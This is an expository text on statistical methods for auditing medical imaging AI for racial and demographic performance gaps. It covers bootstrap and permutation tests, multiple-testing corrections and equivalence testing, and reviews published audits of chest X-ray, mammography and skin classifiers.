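Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, examined six summary measures of this kind, including the best-worst gap, the ratio of the best to the worst, and the variance of the groups' values. All six overestimated the true differences in simulations. For the variance, they derived the size of the error:

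expected variance of the measured values = true variance + average of the groups' squared standard errors

The correction subtracts the mean squared standard error from the measured variance between groups and sets a negative result to zero. If four groups have TPRs of 82%, 81%, 79% and 78%, the measured variance is 3.3 squared points. If each TPR has a standard error of 2 points, the correction subtracts 4, so the corrected variance is zero. The 4-point gap between the best and worst groups is about what chance would produce.

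A bootstrap interval for the corrected variance has to allow for two rounds of chance variation, because the measured rates differ from the true rates and the resampled rates differ from the measured ones. Lum and colleagues allow for both by using a larger variance for each group in a bootstrap sample, 2Y(1 − Y)/n − Y(1 − Y)/n², where Y is the group's rate in that sample and n is the number of cases. They tested this "double correction" on simulated data with 5,000 people in 100 groups.

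| Simulated groups | Coverage of 95% intervals, no correction | Single correction | Double correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same size, same true performance | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
| Different sizes, same true performance | 0% | 0% | 99.3% |
| Same size, different true performance | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
| Different sizes, different true performance | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

In another test, on a model that predicts income from US census data, the uncorrected intervals indicated differences in TPR between racial groups and between age groups, whereas the double-corrected intervals included zero. The double correction adjusts the variance, which is harder to explain to a hospital than a gap in percentage points. Its formula also assumes independent cases, so an auditor with several X-rays per patient would have to use the effective sample size for n.

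### Testing the best-worst gap

Lotfinia and colleagues keep the best-worst gap and calculate how large it would be if the groups differed only by chance. Their test has five steps.

1. Calculate the measure in each group *j*, written m_j, and the gap, Δ = max(m_j) − min(m_j). Only groups with at least 20 labeled images count, including at least one with the finding and one without.
2. Draw patients with replacement, keeping all of each patient's images, and recalculate the measure in every group. Call the result m*_j.
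3. Subtract each group's original value to get m*_j − m_j. This step, called recentering, removes any real difference between the groups and leaves only the variation due to chance.
4. Calculate the gap between the largest and smallest of these recentered values, Δ° = max(m*_j − m_j) − min(m*_j − m_j).
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for B = 1,000 resamples. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of resamples with Δ° ≥ Δ) / (1 + B)

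Suppose three groups have TPRs of 88%, 84% and 80%, a gap of 8 points. In one resample, the TPRs are 86%, 85% and 83%. Subtracting the original TPRs gives recentered values of −2, +1 and +3, so the recentered gap is 5 points. If 39 of 1,000 resamples have a recentered gap of at least 8 points, p = 40/1,001 = 0.04. The average recentered gap is the gap to expect by chance, and the researchers report it next to the measured gap.

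Recentering matters because an ordinary bootstrap interval for the gap between the best and worst groups almost never includes zero. One of Lotfinia and colleagues' models for pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall) had a racial gap in AUC of 0.041, with a percentile interval of 0.017 to 0.112. The p-value after correction for multiple tests was 0.54, even though a reader would take that interval as evidence of a real difference.

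A significant result means that at least two groups differ but does not identify them. The auditor still has to look at the individual values and the intervals for pairs of groups.

### Permutation tests

A permutation test also estimates the gaps that chance alone would produce. The auditor shuffles the race labels among the patients, recalculates the gap, and repeats this many times. If few of the shuffled gaps are as large as the real one, the real gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

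A plain permutation test is exact if the groups are identical in every respect, including how many patients have the finding and how sick they are. Statisticians call this hypothesis the strong null. Racial groups in hospital data are rarely so alike, and the auditor wants to test only the weak null, that the TPR or the AUC is the same. The test can reject far too often when only the weak null is true.

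*Evaluating Fairness Using Permutation Tests* (DiCiccio, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2020) demonstrated this with two simulated groups of 200 people. The classifier detected 90% of positives in both groups, but 80% of group A and 20% of group B were positive. The plain test at the 5% level found a difference in 12.2% of 10,000 simulations.

Shuffling the group labels evens out the number of positives in each group. Group A has about 160 positives and group B about 40, so the standard error of the gap is √(0.09/160 + 0.09/40), or 5.3 points. After shuffling, each group has about 100 positives, and the standard error is 4.2 points. The shuffled gaps therefore vary less than real gaps do, and the test too often finds an ordinary gap significant.

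The remedy is to studentize the gap, or divide it by its standard error. The auditor calculates this ratio for the real groups and again after every shuffle, with a new standard error each time. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which the ratio is at least as large as the real one, ignoring the sign. In the same simulation, the studentized test gave a false alarm 4.9% of the time, compared with 10.8% for a basic bootstrap test. DiCiccio and colleagues also tested FairTest, an earlier auditing tool that uses a plain permutation test. FairTest rejected a true hypothesis of no correlation in 75% of simulations, compared with 4.3% for their method.

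The formula above gives the standard error for a TPR, and DeLong's method can give it for an AUC. If a measure has no formula, the auditor can bootstrap the standard error, but 1,000 bootstrap rounds for each of 1,000 shuffles means recalculating the measure a million times. DiCiccio and colleagues save time by using the standard deviation of the shuffled gaps as the standard error for every shuffle, which they say gives almost the same answer.

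Another option is to shuffle the group labels separately among patients with the finding and those without it, so that each group keeps its own prevalence. The test is exact if patients with the finding are alike in the two groups, and so are patients without it. This isn't true if, for example, one group has milder disease.

With repeated X-rays, the shuffle has to move whole patients, and the standard error has to allow for the similarity between their images.

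### Comparing each group with everyone else

Comparing every pair of groups takes 6 tests for four racial groups and 190 for 20 groups defined by race, sex and age. Sutariya and Petersen instead compare each group with its complement, so 20 groups need only 20 tests. For race alone, the complement of Black patients is all other patients. When several attributes define a group, Sutariya and Petersen require the complement to differ on all of them. The complement of women under 25 is then men aged 25 or over, which leaves out older women and younger men.

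Their Python toolbox, *meval*, implements this comparison with DiCiccio and colleagues' studentized permutation test. It needs only a table of each image's score, label and patient characteristics. The user chooses the measures, the smallest group to include and the number of attributes to combine. The toolbox produces an interactive report showing each group's interval, ROC curve and operating point at the shared threshold. If there are too many groups to display, it ranks them by gap size and p-value combined and shows the top ones. Those gaps will tend to look larger than they are, because groups whose gaps are inflated by chance are more likely to be selected.

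Sutariya and Petersen also chose this design to stop auditors from picking which groups to test after seeing the results. However, the complement mixes groups in proportions that depend on the hospital. In MIMIC-CXR, Black patients are compared mostly with white patients, and white patients mostly with Black patients. Pooling can also make the complement's AUC differ from the group's even if every group has the same AUC, a problem that error rates don't have. With only a few racial groups, comparing pairs gives clearer answers.

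### Correcting for many tests

Comparing 6 pairs of racial groups on TPR, FPR and AUC for 13 findings takes 13 × 6 × 3 = 234 tests. If the classifier treated every group equally, about 12 of these tests would be significant at the 5% level by chance. An auditor who reported only those 12 could make a fair classifier look biased.

Two corrections for multiple testing are common. The Holm-Bonferroni method limits the chance of even one false alarm among all the tests. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/*m*, where *m* is the number of tests, the next with 0.05/(*m* − 1), and so on. It stops at the first p-value above its threshold, and only the results before that one count as significant. The Benjamini-Hochberg method limits the false discovery rate, the average share of false alarms among the results reported as significant. It finds the largest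 *k* for which the *k*-th smallest p-value is at most *k* × 0.05/*m*, and counts that result and all those with smaller p-values as significant.

With five tests, the methods work as follows.

| p-value | Holm-Bonferroni limit | Significant | Benjamini-Hochberg limit | Significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.010 | Yes | 0.010 | Yes |
| 0.011 | 0.0125 | Yes | 0.020 | Yes |
| 0.020 | 0.0167 | No | 0.030 | Yes |
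| 0.035 | 0.025 | No | 0.040 | Yes |
| 0.300 | 0.050 | No | 0.050 | No |

With 234 tests, the first Holm-Bonferroni limit is 0.0002, so the largest gap must be about 3.7 standard errors to be significant, compared with 1.96 for a single test. Benjamini-Hochberg is more lenient when there are many real differences. If 20 of the 234 p-values are below 0.0043, all 20 are significant, and on average about one of them would be a false alarm.

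The number of resamples must be large enough for these limits. With 1,000 resamples, the smallest possible p-value in Lotfinia and colleagues' test is 1/1,001, or about 0.001, so no result could meet the first Holm-Bonferroni limit for 234 tests, however large the gap. Meeting that limit takes at least 4,679 resamples.

The result also depends on which tests the auditor corrects together. Sutariya and Petersen use Holm-Bonferroni. Lotfinia and colleagues use Benjamini-Hochberg and correct separately for each measure and patient attribute. For example, they correct the tests for racial gaps in FPR together across all 416 of their chest X-ray models. The best protection is to run fewer tests. A hospital that plans to use a model for two findings could decide beforehand to compare the TPR and FPR of three other groups with those of the largest group, which makes 12 tests instead of 234.

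### Flagging groups and certifying them

Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, argue that the right correction for multiple testing depends on whether the auditor wants to flag groups or certify them. Flagging a group means reporting that the model does worse for it by more than a set tolerance, and certifying a group means reporting that the model does well enough for it. They consider a false flag less serious than a false certificate, so they control the false discovery rate when flagging and the chance of making even one error when certifying.

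To flag groups, they compare each group's error rate with the rate for the whole population. They bootstrap the standard error *s* of the difference and calculate

p = 1 − Φ((difference − tolerance) / *s*)

where Φ is the cumulative probability of a standard normal variable. If a group's FPR is 12 points above the average, with a standard error of 3 points and a tolerance of 5, the p-value is 1 − Φ(2.33) = 0.01. The Benjamini-Hochberg method then decides which groups to flag. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) uses the same correction with a different way of calculating the p-values.

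Cherian and Candès applied their method to COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants' risk of reoffending, using data on 6,781 defendants. They divided the defendants by race, sex and age, set the tolerance at 5 points and limited the false discovery rate to 10%. The method flagged nearly every subgroup under 25 for a high FPR. Earlier work had reported a high FPR for Black defendants, and Cherian and Candès traced much of it to the younger ones.

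To certify groups, the method calculates intervals that all hold at once with 95% probability. In each bootstrap round, it measures how far every group's resampled difference is from the original one, in units of that group's standard error, and records the largest distance. The 95th percentile of these largest distances replaces 1.96 in the intervals, and is about 2.5 for four separate groups of reasonable size. The bootstrap accounts for correlated errors between overlapping groups, such as Black patients and Black women, so the intervals can be narrower than with a Bonferroni correction. To keep the calculation stable, the method uses a cruder standard error for groups with less than a set share of the data, such as 1%, and their intervals widen rapidly as the groups get smaller.

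Comparing groups with the population average makes a gap for the largest group hard to find, since that group largely determines the average. In MIMIC-CXR, the FPR of Glocker and colleagues' effusion model was 7 points higher for white patients than for Black patients, but less than 2 points above the overall rate. An auditor who flagged groups with an FPR more than 5 points above the overall rate would have flagged neither group.

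### Showing that a gap is small

Failing to find a difference is not evidence that none exists, as the example of the group with 60 effusions showed. An equivalence test instead takes as its null hypothesis that the gap is at least as large as a set margin, so rejecting it is evidence that the gap is smaller. The auditor chooses the margin before seeing the results, based on how much harm is acceptable. For TPR, a margin of 5 percentage points means accepting up to five more missed cases per 100 patients with the finding in one group than in the other.

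The usual procedure is to run two tests at the 5% level, one with the null hypothesis that the gap is +5 points or more and one with the null hypothesis that it is −5 points or less. Both tests reject their null hypotheses when the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies entirely between −5 and +5. The table shows four invented audits with a 5-point margin.

| Patients with the finding, per group | TPR, A and B | 95% interval for the gap (points) | 90% interval (points) | Result |
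|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 84%, 83% | −6.3 to 8.3 | −5.1 to 7.1 | Inconclusive |
| 1,000 | 84%, 83% | −2.3 to 4.3 | −1.7 to 3.7 | Equivalent |
| 10,000 | 84%, 82% | 1.0 to 3.0 | 1.1 to 2.9 | Different, but equivalent within the margin |
| 1,000 | 84%, 74% | 6.5 to 13.5 | 7.0 to 13.0 | Different by more than the margin |

The first two audits both measured a gap of 1 point and found no significant difference, but only the larger audit supports a claim that the classifier works about equally well in both groups. In the third, a significance test alone would have pointed to a problem, even though the auditor had already judged the gap acceptable.

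Showing equivalence takes many patients. If both groups have a true TPR of 80%, an audit needs about 1,100 patients with the finding in each group to have an 80% chance of showing equivalence within 5 points. At 10% prevalence, that means about 11,000 patients per group. In one of Cherian and Candès's simulations, their certification method identified 14.5% of the qualifying subgroups with 100 observations and 70.9% with 1,600. An auditor who lists only the groups that passed needs to correct for multiple tests. This is unnecessary when claiming that every pair of groups is within the margin, because all the tests have to succeed.

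Lotfinia and colleagues recommend equivalence tests for future audits but did not run any. They report instead the critical value of each test, which is roughly the smallest measured gap that would have been significant before correction for multiple tests:

critical value = average of the recentered gaps + 1.645 × their standard deviation

For racial gaps in AUC within MIMIC-CXR, the median critical value was 0.082. A measured gap of 0.07 would typically not have been statistically significant, although a gap that size could matter to patients.

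A true gap must be larger than the critical value for a test to find it reliably, because a true gap equal to the critical value will produce a measured gap below it about half the time. In the example with 528 of 600 effusions detected in group A and 48 of 60 in group B, the standard error of the gap is 5.3 points. The critical value is about 10 points, but the true gap would have to be about 15 points for the test to have an 80% chance of finding it. The audit would probably have missed a true gap of 8 points.

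Lotfinia and colleagues tested how well their method detects a real difference in AUC between groups. They shuffled race among patients, then added random noise to the scores of the smallest group. Noise half as large as the usual spread of scores produced a median AUC gap of 0.042, and the test was significant 25% of the time before correction. Noise as large as the spread produced a median gap of 0.078, and the test was still not significant more than a third of the time.

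### Very small groups

Suppose a classifier detects 14 of 20 effusions in a small racial group, and its TPR for all patients is 82%. The group's TPR is 70%, with a Wilson interval of 48% to 85%, so the model may be missing half of this group's effusions or detecting them as well as it does in patients overall.

One option for a small group is to pool it with another, but the pooled TPR doesn't show how the classifier performs in either group. If it detects 14 of 20 effusions in one group and 18 of 20 in the other, the pooled TPR is 32/40, or 80%, while the separate TPRs are 70% and 90%. It makes more sense to pool several years of data from one hospital, provided that the model, equipment and labeling stayed the same. Pooling hospitals is riskier. In Lotfinia and colleagues' test data, all 552 Hispanic patients came from MIMIC-CXR and 1,082 of the 1,407 Asian patients came from CheXpert,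 so a difference between these groups in the combined data could be a difference between the hospitals. It is safer to calculate the gap within each hospital and average the results.

A model-based estimate borrows information from the other groups. In its simplest form, it is a weighted average of the group's own rate and the overall rate:

estimate = w × group's rate + (1 − w) × overall rate, with w = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

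Here σ is the standard error of the group's rate, and τ is the standard deviation of the true rates between groups, which can be estimated as the square root of Lum and colleagues' corrected variance. The small group has σ = 10.2 points, so if τ is 4 points, w is 0.13 and the group's estimate is 80.4%. With the same τ, a group of 600 with σ = 1.5 points has w = 0.88, so its estimate stays close to its measured rate. Lum and colleagues cite random-effects models and meta-analysis, which combines the results of separate studies, as established sources of such methods.

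The estimate for the small group has an approximate 95% range of 73% to 88%, much narrower than the Wilson interval. Most of that precision comes from assuming that the group resembles the others, rather than from the data on its 20 patients. That assumption is doubtful in an audit, which looks for groups on which the classifier performs unusually badly. Model-based estimates are useful for ranking many small groups for follow-up, but an auditor should not use one to declare a group safe, and should report the raw count next to it.

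Leaving small groups out of the analysis makes the results less noisy and may change them. Wohlrapp, Bubeck and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Impact of Medical Image Reconstruction on Downstream AI Fairness*, studied whether AI models that clean up noisy X-rays widen a CheXpert classifier's gaps, measured as the largest difference in TPR or FPR between any two groups. For race, none of the 36 combinations of finding and clean-up model showed a significant change, because the error bars were large. Some changes became significant when they excluded the smallest groups. A single tiny group can have the best or worst rate by chance, which makes the measure noisy. However, Lum and colleagues caution that removing small groups may further marginalize already marginalized people.

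An auditor can avoid both problems by testing the best-worst gap only among the groups that are large enough, and listing each small group separately with its counts, its interval and a statement that the data do not support a conclusion. That statement may apply to only one error rate. For example, the group with 20 effusions could easily have 500 patients without effusion. An FPR of 20% among them would have an interval of 17% to 24%, which is precise enough to compare with other groups.

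## What audits of imaging models have found

Most audits of chest X-ray classifiers have found racial gaps in TPR or FPR at a global threshold. Within a single hospital, the gaps in AUC have been small or too uncertain to confirm. There are fewer audits of classifiers for mammograms, skin photographs, eye images and pathology slides, and those audits usually include very few sick patients from the smaller racial groups.

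### The 2021 study of underdiagnosis

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues trained a DenseNet-121, an image-recognition network with 121 layers, on each of three collections of chest X-rays. These were MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert and ChestX-ray14, which has 112,120 images from the research hospital of the US National Institutes of Health. They trained a fourth model on all three collections combined, a total of 707,626 images of 129,819 patients. For each model, they used one threshold for all patients and chose it to maximize F1.

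Only MIMIC-CXR had data on race at the time, so the racial results come from a single hospital. For the "no finding" label, the FPR was higher for Black and Hispanic patients than for other groups, so the classifier called a larger share of the sick patients in these two groups healthy. The FPR was also higher for women, for patients under 20 and for patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance program for people with low incomes. It was higher still for some combinations of these groups, such as Hispanic women compared with white women. Patients the classifier wrongly called healthy were more likely than other sick patients to have a lung lesion and less likely to have a pleural effusion.

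Groups with a high FPR had a low false negative rate (FNR), so the model flagged fewer of their healthy patients as ill. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues concluded that the model was selectively underdiagnosing these groups, because random errors would have raised both rates. But a shift in one group's scores also produces this pattern when all groups share one threshold, and the study compared groups only on measures that depend on the threshold. Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker dispute what the gaps mean.

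The study's 95% intervals reflect only the five training seeds and leave out the uncertainty from the choice of test patients, which Lotfinia and colleagues estimated from the published group sizes. When they divided patients by both race and sex, the largest gap in the "no finding" FPR was 12.2 percentage points. Chance alone would produce a gap of about 1.7 points if every image came from a different patient, and about 3.6 points after a correction for repeated images, so the observed gap is much too large to be a sampling accident.

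In *CheXclusion*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Liu and colleagues (2020) measured racial gaps in true positive rate (TPR) for 14 labels in MIMIC-CXR. The gap between the best and worst groups averaged 22.6 percentage points. It was smallest for "no finding", at 11.9 points, and largest for pneumonia, at 44.0. Hispanic patients had a TPR below that of the median group for 9 of the 13 findings, more often than any other group.

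These figures probably exaggerate the true gaps because one of the six groups compared was very small. American Indian and Alaska Native patients accounted for only 0.29% of the images. A test set of about 37,000 images would include at most about 100 of theirs, with perhaps a handful showing pneumonia, so their TPR could easily be the highest or lowest by chance.

### A smaller test with balanced groups

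Sutariya and Petersen repeated the "no finding" analysis in 2025 with their own DenseNet-121 and one frontal X-ray per patient. They built a racially balanced test set by drawing 35 positive images for each of 11 labels from each of five racial groups, or all available images if there were fewer. Specificity again differed significantly between groups, but AUC did not.

The test set gave a much more precise estimate of specificity than of AUC. Each group had about 350 images on average, and about 35 of them had no finding. Specificity for the "no finding" label depends on the other 315 or so, but the AUC depends on both kinds. With these numbers, an AUC of 0.80 has a margin of error of about ±0.09 by Hanley and McNeil's formula. Two groups' AUCs would have to differ by about 0.13 for the difference to be significant in a single test at the 5% level, and Sutariya and Petersen used a stricter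 level. Their case study confirms the gap in specificity but provides little evidence about whether the model ranks patients equally well in every group.

### 117 models in two hospitals

Lotfinia and colleagues tested whether the same pattern holds for many models. They used nine publicly available encoders (networks that turn an image into a list of numbers) without further training. For each encoder and each of 13 findings, they fitted a logistic regression that predicts the finding from those numbers, which made 117 models. The training images came from six collections of chest X-rays. Each model had one threshold, which gave 80% sensitivity on validation images.

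The researchers could compare racial groups in MIMIC-CXR, with 11,179 test patients, and in CheXpert, with 9,810. The table shows the gap between the groups with the best and worst results, in AUC or percentage points.

| Measure | | MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert | Both hospitals pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | Models with a significant gap | 0 of 117 | 0 of 117 | 40 of 117 |
| | Median gap | 0.060 | 0.034 | 0.059 |
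| | Median gap expected by chance | 0.046 | 0.033 | 0.035 |
| FPR | Models with a significant gap | 107 of 117 | 54 of 117 | 117 of 117 |
| | Median gap | 11.8 points | 5.9 points | 21.0 points |
| | Median gap expected by chance | 3.8 points | 2.9 points | 3.0 points |
| TPR | Models with a significant gap | 0 of 117 | 0 of 117 | 70 of 117 |

In the median MIMIC-CXR model, the racial group with the highest FPR had about 12 more false positives per 100 X-rays without the finding than the group with the lowest. In CheXpert, the difference was about 6.

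In MIMIC-CXR, Hispanic patients had the lowest FPR in 89 of the 117 models and the lowest sensitivity in 61, while white patients had the highest FPR in 75. Among patients under 40, the median model gave a false alarm for 13% of X-rays without the finding from Hispanic patients and 28% of those from white patients. It detected 50% of cases in Hispanic patients and 70% in white patients. In CheXpert, where the researchers compared only white, Black and Asian patients, Black patients had the lowest FPR in 68 models and the lowest sensitivity in 69.

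These models detect specific findings, so a low FPR and a low sensitivity together mean that the model is less likely to call a patient positive, whether or not the patient has the finding. Lotfinia and colleagues therefore found a disparity in the same direction as the 2021 study, in which the "no finding" classifier too often called Black and Hispanic patients healthy.

Racial groups may also differ in age and in the angle of their X-rays, since technicians often X-ray very sick patients from the front instead of from behind. Lotfinia and colleagues therefore compared patients in the same age band and hospital whose X-rays were taken from the same view. The average FPR gap was still significant in 88 models, compared with 114 when they matched patients only by hospital.

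### Why no TPR gap was significant

A small group has few images with any one finding. The MIMIC-CXR test set has 2,180 images of Hispanic patients. If 5% show a particular finding, the TPR depends on 109 images and the FPR on 2,071. Suppose the TPR is 80% and the FPR is 20%. With design effects for repeated images of about 2.1 for the TPR and 4.4 for the FPR, the margins of error are about ±11 points and ±4 points. With these margins, a gap of 8 points could be significant for the FPR but not for the TPR.

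The absence of significant TPR gaps is weak evidence that the classifiers detect disease equally well in every group. In MIMIC-CXR, the group with the lowest FPR also had the lowest TPR much more often than chance would predict, which suggests that some of the TPR gaps are real.

### Why pooling the hospitals produced AUC gaps

All the Hispanic test patients are from Boston and most of the Asian patients are from Stanford, so a classifier that works better at one hospital will appear to work better for the groups whose patients mostly come from there.

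The pleural effusion classifiers in *CheXclusion* had an AUC of 0.93 in MIMIC-CXR and 0.89 in CheXpert. If a single classifier had these AUCs for every race in each hospital, its AUC in the combined data would be 0.93 for Hispanic patients and probably closer to 0.89 for Asian patients, even though race made no difference in either hospital.

Pooling also increases the number of patients, so a test can detect smaller gaps. The median AUC gap was almost the same in the pooled data (0.059) as in MIMIC-CXR alone (0.060), but the gap expected by chance fell from 0.046 to 0.035. Some of the 40 significant gaps could therefore be real differences that are too small to detect with either hospital's patients alone. Lotfinia and colleagues partly checked this by averaging the gaps within the two hospitals, and again found no significant AUC gap. That test typically needed a gap of at least 0.066,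 so it could have missed smaller differences.

### How large an AUC gap could be

The median critical value for AUC in MIMIC-CXR was 0.082, so the audit would usually have missed a gap of 0.06. In the example of milder disease, a gap of that size (an AUC of 0.80 instead of 0.86) meant ten more missed cases per 100 sick patients at the same FPR. The audit shows that groups have different FPRs at the global threshold, but not that the models rank patients equally well in every group.

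Another limit is that the classifiers are simple and use unchanged encoders, whereas developers often retrain the whole network. Two of the nine encoders had also seen many of the test images during their own training, although the results were much the same without them.

### Racially balanced pretraining

One possible remedy is to train on equal numbers of images from each racial group. Lotfinia and colleagues tested this by pretraining 22 encoders on MIMIC-CXR images before fitting the logistic regressions. They trained some encoders on all 180,300 training images and others on a balanced set of 27,880, with 5,576 from each of five racial categories. For some, they used radiology reports with the words for race, sex and age removed, or with a sentence stating them added. They also used an untrained encoder with random weights. These 23 encoders produced 299 models.

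| Encoder | Models | Models with a significant FPR gap | Median FPR gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public encoders, for comparison | 117 | 114 | 9.2 |
| Pretrained on the natural racial mix | 156 | 146 | 8.9 |
| Pretrained on balanced racial groups | 78 | 75 | 9.6 |
| Pretrained on reports without demographic terms | 26 | 25 | 9.2 |
| Pretrained on reports stating race, sex and age | 26 | 26 | 10.2 |
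| Random weights | 13 | 13 | 9.3 |

The gaps in the table are averages of the gaps within the two hospitals. None of the 299 models had a significant racial gap in AUC in either hospital. Switching to balanced data significantly changed the FPR gap in only 15 of 78 paired comparisons, and it increased the gap in 7 of them.

The result for random weights suggests that the FPR gap does not depend on anything an encoder learns in pretraining. It doesn't rule out a benefit from balanced data in general, because the researchers balanced only the images for the encoder, while the logistic regressions still learned from the ordinary mix of patients. The 299 models also share the same test patients, so their results are not independent.

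### Models that learn from images and reports

*Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) audited CheXzero, a vision-language model. CheXzero learned from MIMIC-CXR images paired with their reports, so it doesn't need a label for each disease. To test for pneumonia, the user compares an image with the sentences "The patient has pneumonia" and "The patient has no pneumonia". The researchers chose the threshold with the best Youden index on validation data.

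In MIMIC-CXR, CheXzero's FPR for "no finding" was higher for Black patients, women and patients aged 18 to 40, and higher still for Black women. A second vision-language model, KAD, gave similar results, so training without disease labels did not remove the pattern found in 2021.

Yang and colleagues also compared CheXzero with a DenseNet trained on labels, and neither was consistently fairer. On the MIMIC-CXR test set, the two had similar AUCs for "no finding" (0.85 and 0.84), and CheXzero had smaller gaps between groups. On data from other hospitals, the DenseNet generally had smaller gaps.

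The study found that CheXzero had a larger gap in missed cases between Black and white patients than three radiologists who read the same 666 CheXpert images. But the model's AUCs for enlarged cardiomediastinum (a widened central part of the chest), pleural effusion and lung opacity were 0.92 to 0.94, roughly on a par with the radiologists.

This comparison involves very few Black patients. If the sample has the same racial mix as the full CheXpert dataset, about 36 of the 666 images come from Black patients, and even fewer of those show any given finding. Yang and colleagues report a p-value of about 10⁻⁹² for the racial comparison on enlarged cardiomediastinum, which is far too small for a sample of this size. The p-value probably comes from comparing two sets of 1,000 bootstrap results. If so, adding resamples would shrink it without adding any patients. The MIMIC-CXR result is based on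 much more data.

### Rare findings

Pham and colleagues trained models to detect 40 findings in MIMIC-CXR, 13 of them rare. Across five training methods with F1 thresholds, the models missed between 94.5% and 98.4% of rare findings in the worst-served racial group. The highest rate came from GroupDRO, a training method designed to improve performance in the worst-performing group.

The thresholds that Pham and colleagues designed to protect the worst-served group helped it less than they helped patients overall. The miss rate for rare findings fell by 6.5 percentage points in the worst-served racial group and by 12.5 points in the whole population, from 86.6% to 74.1%. The difference between the two miss rates therefore grew from about 8 points to about 14.

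These figures are uncertain because the test set had few positive labels for the 13 rare findings. It had 2,889 in total, an average of about 220 per finding, and only 48 for one. A group with 3% of the patients would have about seven cases of the average rare finding. The researchers calculated confidence intervals only for their other dataset, from Vietnam, which does not record race.

### Breast screening

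*Subgroup Performance of a Commercial Digital Breast Tomosynthesis Model* (Brown-Mulry, Isaac and colleagues, 2025) is a large recent audit of mammography by race. The researchers tested INSIGHT DBT, a commercial product for three-dimensional mammograms, on 163,449 screening examinations at four hospitals in the Emory network in Atlanta, using the vendor's threshold of 0.10. Black women had 46% of the examinations but made up only 4% of the patients in the product's training data. The vendor, Lunit, helped fund the study and employs some of its authors.

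| Group | Cancers found at screening | TPR (95% CI) | FPR | AUC (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 619 | 77% (73% to 80%) | 7% | 0.92 (0.91 to 0.94) |
| Black | 653 | 71% (67% to 74%) | 7% | 0.91 (0.89 to 0.92) |
| Asian | 61 | 69% (57% to 81%) | 8% | 0.88 (0.82 to 0.92) |

Brown-Mulry and colleagues report no statistically significant difference by race, but the model missed about six more of every 100 cancers in Black women than in white women. Newcombe's method applied to the rounded figures gives a confidence interval of about 1 to 11 points for this gap in TPR. The gap would be significant in a single test at the 5% level, although the two groups' separate intervals overlap slightly.

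This gap differs from the typical one in chest X-rays because the FPR was the same for both groups. Lowering the threshold for Black women would detect more of their cancers but would also give them a higher FPR than white women. Differences in cancer type may explain some of the gap, since the model detected 83% of invasive cancers but only 55% of non-invasive ones. A group with a larger share of non-invasive cancers would have a lower TPR even if the model detected each type equally well in both groups.

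Other studies of Emory patients have had mixed results. In *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification*, Woo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to classify small patches of mammograms as normal or potentially abnormal. False negatives were about 1.2 times as likely for white patients as for other patients (p = 0.050). The difference was not significant when Woo and colleagues compared white patients with Black patients alone. Race did not predict false positives after they adjusted for breast density and other features.

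False positives differed by race in *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* (2026), which covers women who had had breast surgery or had a clip left in the breast after a biopsy. Its published counts of examinations without cancer can be used to calculate the false positive rate for white women and for all other women.

| | White women | All other women |
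|---|---|---|
| Previous surgery | 129 of 1,996 (6.5%) | 73 of 847 (8.6%) |
| Biopsy clip only | 101 of 1,660 (6.1%) | 91 of 926 (9.8%) |

The difference is 2 points for women with previous surgery and almost 4 points for those with a clip. These figures don't adjust for age, which was higher among the women with false positives.

UK studies mostly compare an AI system with a human reader within each ethnic group. This doesn't show whether the system works equally well in all groups, because it could match the reader in each group and still miss more cancers in one of them. Kelly and colleagues found no notable differences between Google's system and the first human reader by ethnicity. The system's specificity was within their margin of 5 points in every ethnic group. For women of mixed ethnicity, its sensitivity was 4.8 points lower than the reader's. The interval ran from 16 points lower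 to no difference, so they could not show that sensitivity was within the margin for this group.

*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (2026) also reports no notable differences across subgroups, but 25 of the 29 had fewer than 300 cancers. With 300 cancers and a sensitivity of 80%, the margin of error is about 4.5 percentage points.

Small groups are a problem even in diverse datasets. *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (Kundu, Doo and colleagues, 2025) used the public part of the Emory dataset and counted a mammogram as positive if the radiologist considered it suspicious. The data include 3,693 positive mammograms from Black patients and 2,822 from white patients, but only 345 from Asian patients, 67 from Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients and 19 from American Indian and Alaska Native patients.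 Some researchers merge the small groups. *Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening with stratified results* (2025), a study of 306,839 UK screening cases, combines Black, Asian, mixed and other ethnicities into a single non-white group, which could hide a gap that affects only one of them.

### Skin, eye and pathology images

Audits of skin-image classifiers usually compare Fitzpatrick skin types, which run from I (lightest) to VI (darkest), instead of racial groups. People of the same race can have quite different skin types.

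Lotfinia and colleagues analyzed the published results of Daneshjou and colleagues, who tested three models on 656 photographs of skin lesions. The AUCs were lower for dark skin than for light skin by 0.09, 0.11 and 0.15, the last being the largest AUC gap in the published studies that Lotfinia and colleagues examined. None of the three gaps was significant after correction for multiple tests, because the smaller group had only 207 images, 48 of them malignant. For two of the models, sensitivity also differed significantly between the groups, by 29 and 46 percentage points.

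The model with the AUC gap of 0.15 had a sensitivity gap of only 4 points and no gap in FPR. It probably called very few lesions malignant in either group, which would keep both gaps small. The small gaps therefore don't show that it works well for dark skin.

Dermatologists who assessed the same photographs had a sensitivity gap of 44 points between the two groups, or 31 points for common diseases alone. Much of the difference may therefore reflect which lesions were in the photographs and how hard they were to judge.

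Lotfinia and colleagues also trained eight skin models and found no significant gap between skin types in AUC, TPR or FPR. The median critical value for AUC was 0.074, so they could have missed a moderate gap.

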